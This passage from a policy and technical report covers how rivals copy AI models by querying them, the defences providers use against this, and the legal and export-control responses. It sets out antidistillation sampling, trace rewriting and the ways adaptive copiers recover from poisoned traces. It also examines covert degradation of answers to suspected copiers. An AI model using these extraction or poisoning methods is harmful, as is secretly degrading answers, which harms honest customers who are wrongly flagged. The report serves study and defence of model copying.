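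*Black-Box Dissector* (2021) reports tests of this defence, called prediction poisoning, on a classifier of small photographs. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 91.56% at a weak setting and fell to 89.45% at a stronger one. The harm to customers who rely on the confidence scores may be greater than these accuracy figures reflect, because the scores can be badly wrong even when the label is right.

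*D-ADD* points out that a copier can undo most of the damage by keeping only the top label. In the example, the copy would then train on (1, 0, 0), which changes its logits by (+0.6, −0.4, −0.2) and so favours the correct class again. The copier loses the detail in the probabilities, but the provider could have withheld that detail by returning only labels.

#### Antidistillation sampling

A language model usually returns only text, so a provider defending against copying has to change which tokens the model writes. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to favour tokens that would harm a student model trained on them. The provider does not know the copier's student model, so the method uses a proxy model instead.

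The provider first chooses a task it wants to protect and measures the proxy's loss on it. It then calculates **g**, the direction in which a change to the proxy's weights would increase that loss fastest. For each possible next token *t*, the provider calculates

Δ(*t*) = [ln *p*(*t*; *θ* + *ε***g**) − ln *p*(*t*; *θ*)] / *ε*,

where *θ* stands for the proxy's weights, *ε* is a small positive number and *p* is the probability of the token given the text so far. If Δ(*t*) is positive, the token is more likely to come from a version of the proxy that is worse at the task. Training on the token should then push a student towards that worse version.

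The teacher chooses its next token with probability proportional to

exp[ln *p*(*t*; teacher) / *τ* + *λ*Δ(*t*)].

Here *τ* is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and *λ* sets the strength of the defence. When *λ* is zero, the teacher generates text as usual.

Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their Δ values are −1, +1 and 0. With *τ* = 1 and *λ* = 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10. The teacher is now most likely to choose the second token, which was already plausible and would do more harm to the student. A higher *λ* would strengthen this effect but also make the teacher choose worse tokens more often.

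Savani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student. The teacher could still answer 70% of the problems correctly while writing traces that left the student worse than before distillation. When they instead made the teacher's output more random by raising the temperature, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before the student did that badly.

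*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that the method often inserts irrelevant tokens at the start of a reasoning trace or between paragraphs. These tokens make the reasoning harder for customers to follow and let a copier notice that something is wrong.

#### Copiers who adapt

Savani and colleagues assumed that a copier would train equally on every trace. Allouah and colleagues tested a student that estimates how useful each trace is and gives the better ones more weight. It largely ignores a trace that breaks down into the word "raiding" repeated over and over, for example. The researchers used this student to test antidistillation sampling and a cheaper defence of their own, called Product-of-Experts. These are their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

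| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student with equal weights | Student with adjusted weights | Time to write an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the ordinary student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only 5. It also raised the teacher's error rate from 13% to 18%, so an honest customer would get about 40% more wrong answers. The customer would also wait almost three times as long for answers.

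Product-of-Experts raises the teacher's probability for each token to the power 1 − *γ* and the proxy's to the power *γ*, then multiplies the two. This makes the teacher less likely to produce tokens that the proxy is unlikely to produce. In the GSM8K test *γ* was 0.65, so the proxy had more influence than the teacher. The method is faster because it doesn't need the gradient-based calculation. A Claude model also rated its traces as easier to check, and one person's ratings of 30 traces mostly agreed with Claude's.

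Allouah and colleagues gave their copier no extra queries and didn't let it rewrite anything, so a real copier might recover more. *DistillGuard* (2026) suggests that a copier could also check answers with other software and discard the wrong ones. Its own tests used copiers who did not adapt, and it describes the results as upper limits on the protection a provider can expect.

Reinforcement learning can also make up for the damage. Javaheri and colleagues used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. The students did worse right after distillation, but after reinforcement learning, those from the two milder settings did almost as well as one trained on unaltered traces, and better than one trained only with reinforcement learning. The strongest setting did lasting harm to the student, but it also made the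 teacher nearly useless to customers. The students had only half a billion parameters, so larger ones might respond differently.

#### Rewriting the reasoning

A provider can also have a second model rewrite a trace after the teacher finishes it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* describes a search for the rewriting instructions that most harm proxy students. The best instructions reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on two sets of mathematics problems. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on one set and 22% on the other, because the rewriting model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes.

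This improvement probably wouldn't carry over to a leading commercial model. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the rewriting model had about 120 billion. A company that uses its best model as the teacher has no better model to correct it, and would have to pay for the extra rewriting.

Two attempts to get round the defence failed. The student did worse when the copier paraphrased the traces before training, and also when the copier gave more weight to the most informative steps. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) reports a similar result for a defence that changes only the style of the reasoning. A stronger paraphrasing program, which could reorder sentences across a paragraph, did not restore the student's performance.

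Javaheri and colleagues are more sceptical because subtle patterns in text often disappear when someone rephrases it. The disagreement may depend on what the defence removes. A capable model should recover useful steps that are still in the trace, even if they are awkwardly written. Rephrasing can't restore steps that have been removed, but honest readers can't use those steps either. Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can seriously reduce the quality of the traces. The rewriting experiments didn't include reinforcement learning after distillation.

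Recent work tries to make the changes less harmful to readers and harder for copiers to spot. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes altering only a few influential parts of a trace. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) warns that a defended model's reasoning can get worse while its correct answers keep its test score up. A test that marks only final answers would miss the harm to a customer who needs the explanation. The paper proposes adding a small component, trained in advance and meant to protect the trace while keeping the reasoning fluent.

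### Altering answers without telling the customer

In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect copying. Help Net Security lists ways to do this, including less detailed reasoning, different routes to the same correct answer and inconsistent style. The agencies also say companies can move suspected copiers to weaker models without notice. If a company confirms the copying, it can alter the responses without telling the operator.

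*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes defences of this type, which a provider switches on only when a customer's behaviour looks suspicious, so most customers don't receive weaker answers. Secretly weakening answers can also waste more of a copier's time than a ban. A banned copier can open a new account immediately, while one who receives poor data may spend weeks training on it. But the agencies say that the accused companies already check answer quality for signs of countermeasures and switch routes automatically when a provider blocks them. Secret changes may therefore work only until the copier's next quality check.

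Even a very accurate detector can wrongly flag many honest customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to copiers. Its detector catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 900 copiers and 999 honest customers, so more than half of the accounts that receive altered answers belong to honest customers.

A customer whose account is wrongly blocked can appeal or find another provider, but one who secretly gets worse answers may not realise anything is wrong. They may spend days looking for a bug in their own software, or act on poor advice because they think they are getting the model's normal answers. The altered answers could also reach a reseller's unrelated customers, and Kimi users if Moonshot relayed their questions to Claude, as Anthropic alleges.

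The agencies recommend telling AI safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes to a model, which would reduce the risk of misleading test results. Ordinary customers would not be told. Changing the model's style would harm them less than weakening it, so a provider could change the style when it only suspects copying and save more damaging measures for confirmed cases. The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to a model's outputs, but stronger protection can make the model less accurate for everyone it applies to.

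### Reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

The best evidence that defences have slowed a copier is a Reuters report of 26 November, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Two anonymous people familiar with the matter said Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

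One person's explanation of one delay is weak evidence for Reuters' conclusion that efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed Chinese AI development. The source may know the project well, and the admission that Z.ai depends on other companies' answers is unflattering to the company. But insiders may also find it easier to blame an American defence than their own mistakes. The word "partly" leaves room for other causes, and GLM-5.5 is a difficult project, with about 3 trillion parameters compared with 750 billion in the model behind GLM-5.4.

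A new American chip rule is another possible cause of the delay. Since 19 November, the Commerce Department has required licences meant to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The model was due that month, so the rule came too late to explain most of the delay, although Z.ai or its suppliers may have changed their plans in advance. It could explain much more of any further delay. The same source says Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

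People familiar with Moonshot say that the time between its major releases could double from six months to a year or more, but only if it loses its overseas computing power. These figures from the report are therefore not evidence about safeguards. If GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's next model are both late, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay came from losing access to Claude's reasoning and how much from losing access to chips.

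Z.ai also continued to release models, publishing GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It says GLM-5.4 matches models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, the safeguards may have delayed Z.ai's largest model but done little to limit the capabilities the company can offer.

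## Release decisions and law when models can be copied

Copying by query weakens the control a developer keeps when it sells a model's answers but not its weights. Some of the evidence suggests that offering a model to the public amounts to a delayed release of its weights. The argument has three premises:

1. Copiers can query a public interface at scale.
2. The answers are enough to rebuild the valuable part of the model.
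3. At least one copier will publish the result.

If all three are true, a developer that opens an interface to its model also causes a later open-weight release, on a date it doesn't choose and without its own safeguards.

### How much of the argument survives

In mid-2026, copiers queried Claude in campaigns of up to 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic says it has since cut off most of the reasoning they were collecting, but anyone with an account can still buy ordinary answers. Copiers can also buy logs of ordinary customers' conversations, in which case the provider has no fraudulent account to ban.

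The claim that answers are enough is the weakest of the three. Students usually score below their teachers, and how much this matters depends on which capabilities are valuable. A company that wants a cheaper programming assistant may be satisfied with most of the teacher's skill, but someone worried about cyberattacks cares about the hardest tasks, where Kimi K3 fell well short of the leading American models.

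Publication looks likely because only one copier has to publish. If five companies copy a model and each has a 40% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. But this assumes that the companies decide independently, and a single government decision could stop all five. The accused companies are all Chinese, and Tencent and Moonshot both released models with weaker cyber skills after Beijing proposed export restrictions.

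The argument also assumes that the capability would have spread more slowly without copying. Z.ai had little chance to query Claude Mythos Preview, yet its model GLM-5.3 produced almost as many complete exploits as Mythos Preview did in one test. For some skills, a rival may catch up at about the same time however the developer releases its model.

Offering a model through a public interface probably lets open-weight models gain some of its skills sooner, especially skills that show in ordinary answers and that a computer can check. Nobody has measured how much sooner. The developer should therefore treat its safeguards on those skills as temporary and use the time they provide to help defenders prepare.

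### Marginal risk with a moving baseline

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging open releases by their marginal risk, meaning the risk a published model adds beyond that from closed models, search engines and other existing tools. An analyst has to name a specific threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and show what the open model changes. When Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to cyberattacks, bioweapons and several other threats, they found too little research to establish the marginal risk.

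Copying makes the comparison harder because what people "can already do" changes with time. Suppose that a model's weights would cause 100 units of harm a year if anyone could download them, and that a published copy, being less capable, would cause 60. Suppose also that the developer's safeguards prevent all harm through its own interface. These are invented numbers for a two-year period:

| Developer's choice | What outsiders can download | Harm over two years |
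|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | The original, for 24 months | 200 |
| Offer a public interface | A copy, from month 6 | 90 |
| Keep the model internal | A rival's independent model, as good as the copy, from month 12 | 60 |

Publishing the weights causes 110 more units of harm than offering an interface. An analyst who ignored copying would put the difference at 140, because they would expect the interface to lead only to the 60 units that come from the independent model. They would also think the interface added no harm compared with internal use, when it adds 30 units. Accounting for copying therefore makes open release look a little less harmful by comparison and public interfaces a little more harmful. If the harm requires an ability that the copy lacks, the copy causes none of it, and the interface is as safe as internal use.

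Assessing marginal risk one release at a time can also mislead developers. Each new open model may add little risk beyond the last, even if ten of them together add a great deal.

In a 2022 paper on structured access, Shevlane argued that developers should restrict how people use a system and prevent them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Distillation is a form of reverse engineering, so a successful distillation campaign means that the developer has failed to meet the second condition. The condition can still be met in part, though. If people copy some of a model's skills through an interface after six months, the interface has protected those skills for six months and still protects the others.

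Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that some future models might be too dangerous to publish, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. They suggested seeking the benefits of openness in other ways, such as staged release and special access for researchers and auditors. These alternatives still carry some risk of copying because outsiders can query the model, but a few hundred known researchers are easier to monitor than the public.

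Advocates of open models answer that restrictions have drawbacks too. Researchers can examine and alter an open-weight model without asking its developer, and much of the research on distillation depended on this access. Companies that host the same open model have to compete on price. If the best models are available only through interfaces, a few companies decide who can use them and for what. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) mentions Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the investor Bill Gurley among the advocates. Huang has a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips for running models.

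People who don't favor open models also worry about concentrated power. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on military AI, NSPM-11, which orders agencies to protect leading models from Chinese distillation. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, it also forbids vendors to disable, without the government's approval, AI systems that American forces depend on. Ordinary customers have no such protection. That same month, users of Claude Fable 5 lost access when Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. If they had downloaded an open-weight model instead, they could have kept using it.

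On the other side, Just Security argues that free copies undermine the business that pays for the original models. American developers spend billions on training and try to recover the money through subscriptions and API fees. If a competitor gives away nearly the same product, developers will have less money for the next model. This concern about incentives is serious, but it applies equally to competitors who catch up honestly.

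### The options compared

A developer can combine several of these options, and each one leaves a different way to copy:

| Option | What a copier can still obtain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing by query | Outsiders can neither use nor test the model |
| Restricted release | Answers that an approved user passes on | Other researchers and companies are shut out |
| Public interface with identity checks | Answers from resellers and old conversations | Honest customers lose privacy |
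| Public interface without reasoning traces | Answers, summaries, actions and grades | Customers can't check the reasoning |
| Open weights | The whole model | Nobody can withdraw it or enforce its safeguards |

Restricting a model to internal use is the only option that completely prevents copying through queries, but a company that needs revenue can't do this with its best models for long. Internal use also lets the company benefit from abilities that nobody outside can examine.

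Restricted release relies more on trusting approved users than on limiting how many requests they send. Suppose a developer approves 50 organisations and each sends 2,000 requests a day. In half a day, a dishonest one could collect 1,000 traces, the number that was enough for the s1 experiment, and its traffic would look normal. But if the developer later found signs of copying, it would have only 50 suspects and could identify them all. That should deter approved users more than the threat of a ban deters someone with a false account.

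Identity checks and hidden reasoning suit a product with millions of customers. They make copying harder but don't prevent it, and hiding the reasoning helps less if the copier can afford reinforcement learning afterwards. If a skill would be dangerous in an open-weight model, a developer would do better to keep it out of the public interface and offer it only to approved users.

#### Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

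Two releases in 2026 came close to this approach. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra more widely in September but reserved its full cyber abilities for a small group. Both companies justified these limits by what the models could do in a cyberattack, which would be a reason for caution even if copying were impossible.

Limits adopted for that reason also keep copiers out, so we can't tell from the restrictions whether the companies feared copying as well. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that Representative Bill Huizenga referred to Mythos in April when he proposed a law against copying, and said the United States had to stop China from stealing such advances. His remarks are evidence of his motives rather than Anthropic's.

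The effects of restricting a model are also unclear. In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable, which Anthropic had offered to the public, to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). If the accusation is true, K3 had a very strong teacher and still did poorly in the British and American cyber tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on a different test, although the company had reportedly given up on collecting solutions from Fable. Two models are too few to settle the matter, but their results don't suggest that access to a particular teacher decides who catches up.

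### The charge of inconsistency

Critics find American developers' complaints about copying hypocritical, because these developers trained their own models on other people's books and websites, often without permission. Just Security quotes Elon Musk describing Anthropic as "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Musk runs a competing AI company, but that doesn't affect whether the charge is true.

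Just Security replies that the copying campaigns used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, that copyright owners can sue American developers in American courts, and that the government has a security interest in stopping the campaigns whatever the developers did. The security interest may justify government action, but it does not answer the charge that the developers are inconsistent. The fraud is a better answer to that charge, although Just Security accepts that developers may have broken websites' terms of service when they collected their data, so both sides may have ignored the conditions of their access.

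In 2025 a federal judge ruled in a case against Anthropic that training Claude on books was fair use, which doesn't require the authors' permission, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. On this view, the test is how a developer obtained the material, so a company can consistently defend its own training while objecting when others use false accounts to collect its models' outputs.

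But the same view would let honest customers train models on answers they had paid for, which developers' terms forbid. Fedasiuk takes roughly this position and would punish the fraud rather than distillation, since any customer can turn a model's outputs into training data. Developers who want to forbid distillation altogether need another argument. They could argue that they need to recover their costs, but authors and publishers can make the same argument.

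### Contract, copyright and trade secrets

A provider's clearest legal claim is breach of contract, because using a leading model's answers to train a competitor without permission violates the provider's terms. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. A reseller's customer, or someone who downloads conversations from a public website, may never have seen the terms. An American company that wins in court may also struggle to collect damages from a company in China.

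Copyright law is poorly suited to preventing this kind of copying. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), an American appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. A model's answer usually has none. OpenAI's terms have also assigned its rights in the output to the customer. Even if a provider owned the text, others could use the ideas and methods in it, because copyright protects only how they are expressed. A student model that learns to solve equations without repeating the sentences in its teacher's answers may therefore not infringe copyright.

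Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's weights plainly qualify. According to Just Security, it is a novel question whether a large collection of the model's answers also qualifies, since the provider sells those answers to the public. American law allows people to discover a secret by reverse engineering but not by misrepresentation, so a provider would have a stronger case against someone who used false identities than against a customer who only broke the terms of service.

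Prosecutors could also use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Just Security thinks the Act may fit the use of fraudulent credentials better than a trade-secret charge, but doubts that prosecutors could enforce an indictment against someone in China. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology policy institute, expects existing computer-fraud and trade-secret laws to be inadequate against large, state-connected campaigns.

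### Memorandum NSTM-4

The White House set out its policy in *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models* (NSTM-4), the memorandum that Kratsios issued on 23 April. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* records that it went to the heads of executive departments and agencies. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) lists four commitments. The administration will share information about campaigns with American companies, help those companies coordinate, work with them on better defences, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign copiers accountable.

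None of these commitments imposes a penalty. Help with coordination may be the most immediately useful of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already exchange some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but they worry that sharing more could break antitrust law. In 2014 the government reassured companies that sharing information about cyberattacks would not normally break that law, and a Just Security article calls for a similar statement about distillation. Competitors who discuss suspicious accounts could also discuss prices or customers, so any exemption would have to be narrow.

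Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai instead read the memorandum as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially its open models. Both readings can be right, since a government can object to fraudulent accounts and also want less competition for its companies.

### H.R. 8283

The main bill on copying in the U.S. Congress, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, is H.R. 8283. Huizenga introduced it on 15 April with John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China. The bill would punish "model extraction attacks", which it defines as taking a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model. The copier must also do at least one of three things:

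- get round access controls, identity checks or geographic limits;
- use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
- break terms that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs.

Under the bill, breaking a company's terms of service is enough for copying to count as an attack, so a private company could change what counts by rewriting its terms. The bill would let officials infer a copier's purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of its queries. It covers only foreign copiers, but from any country, so a French university that paid for its own account and trained a small model on the answers could fall within the definition, while an American university that did the same could not. The Center for Data Innovation supports action but wants changes to protect legitimate research.

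Under the version introduced in April, the government would have 180 days to identify the copiers and the foreign businesses that sell them accounts. The State Department would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", and the president could choose to freeze the assets of those responsible. Officials would also vote on whether to restrict exports to them. The vote would cover only copying done after the first assessment, so the 2026 campaigns would not trigger it.

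The public list could improve the evidence about copying as well as punish copiers. Just Security concedes that the public record doesn't yet show how much any particular Chinese company depends on distillation, and that the debate has relied on disclosures by the companies whose models were copied. A government assessment might help, and it would be more convincing if the accused companies could see and answer the evidence. The bill as introduced does not require giving them that chance.

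The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 April by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 8283*. In May, the Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031. It was apparently still pending in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) called on the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

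Supporters hoped to attach H.R. 8283 to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes several chip-export bills that lawmakers were trying to add to the defence bill, but does not list H.R. 8283 among them. If H.R. 8283 doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses. The unanimous committee vote suggests that some Democrats would support it.

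A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the standards agency NIST define distillation attacks and develop voluntary defences with companies. Its sponsors introduced it on 22 October and the House sent it to committee, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

### The Entity List and China's response

The American government can restrict exports to the companies accused of copying under existing law. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology covered by export rules. To add an organisation, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it threatens American security or foreign policy. Republicans on the House China committee want the department to consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

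Z.ai's experience suggests that a listing alone might achieve little. The department listed the company, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025 for its alleged role in military modernisation. Anthropic nevertheless attributed millions of exchanges to it in June and July 2026, and Z.ai went on to publish some of the best open-weight models. Companies can rent chips abroad, and Just Security cites research showing that listed Chinese companies have set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. The listing may still have raised Z.ai's costs, and other companies might fear it more if the government made clear that stopping would get them off the list.

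On 23 November the department listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* that the stated reason was a risk that Apex would divert advanced chips, so the listing was not a penalty for copying Claude. Alibaba told Bloomberg that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to use every legal means to defend itself, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. Alibaba had some reason for confidence, because in October an American judge had blocked certain Pentagon restrictions on it in a case over a separate list of alleged military companies.

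China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses accusations of distillation to contain its AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). American AI companies sell little in China, so Beijing would gain little by restricting them. Just Security expects Beijing to limit exports of critical minerals instead, as it has done before, and notes that the United States has little capacity to refine heavy rare earths. Sanctions on a Chinese developer could also affect American companies that built products on its open-weight models. These companies' existing copies would keep working, but the companies might not know whether they could lawfully get updates or support.

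### The chip rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November regulates computing power but does not cover queries to AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department agency that issued it, says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing chip limits. According to The National Law Review (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The limit also applies to groups of linked data centres. Existing centres above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

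An Nvidia H100 rates about 15,800 of these units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. A copier needs far fewer to fine-tune a model on someone else's answers. The s1 team's largest run, on all 59,000 reasoning traces, would take about half an hour on 760 H100s. Training a base model would take much longer. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need more than seven months to train Kimi K2.5, and Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is larger.

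The rule therefore affects copying in two opposite ways. A company with less computing power has more reason to collect answers instead of working out its own. But it also needs computing power to train a base model that can learn from those answers, and for reinforcement learning afterwards. The first effect should be stronger for a company that already has a good base model, and the second for a company that needs a new one. The Business Times says that chip limits and defences against distillation together threaten Chinese developers' ability to build competitive models at much lower cost. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the American think tank IAPS, had called for one policy that addressed both, but the November rule covers only chips.

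The rule also abolishes an export control on the weights of the most powerful closed models. The department had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce this control. The control would have done little to stop people from copying a model through queries, because they never receive the original weights. It also exempted weights that anyone could download.
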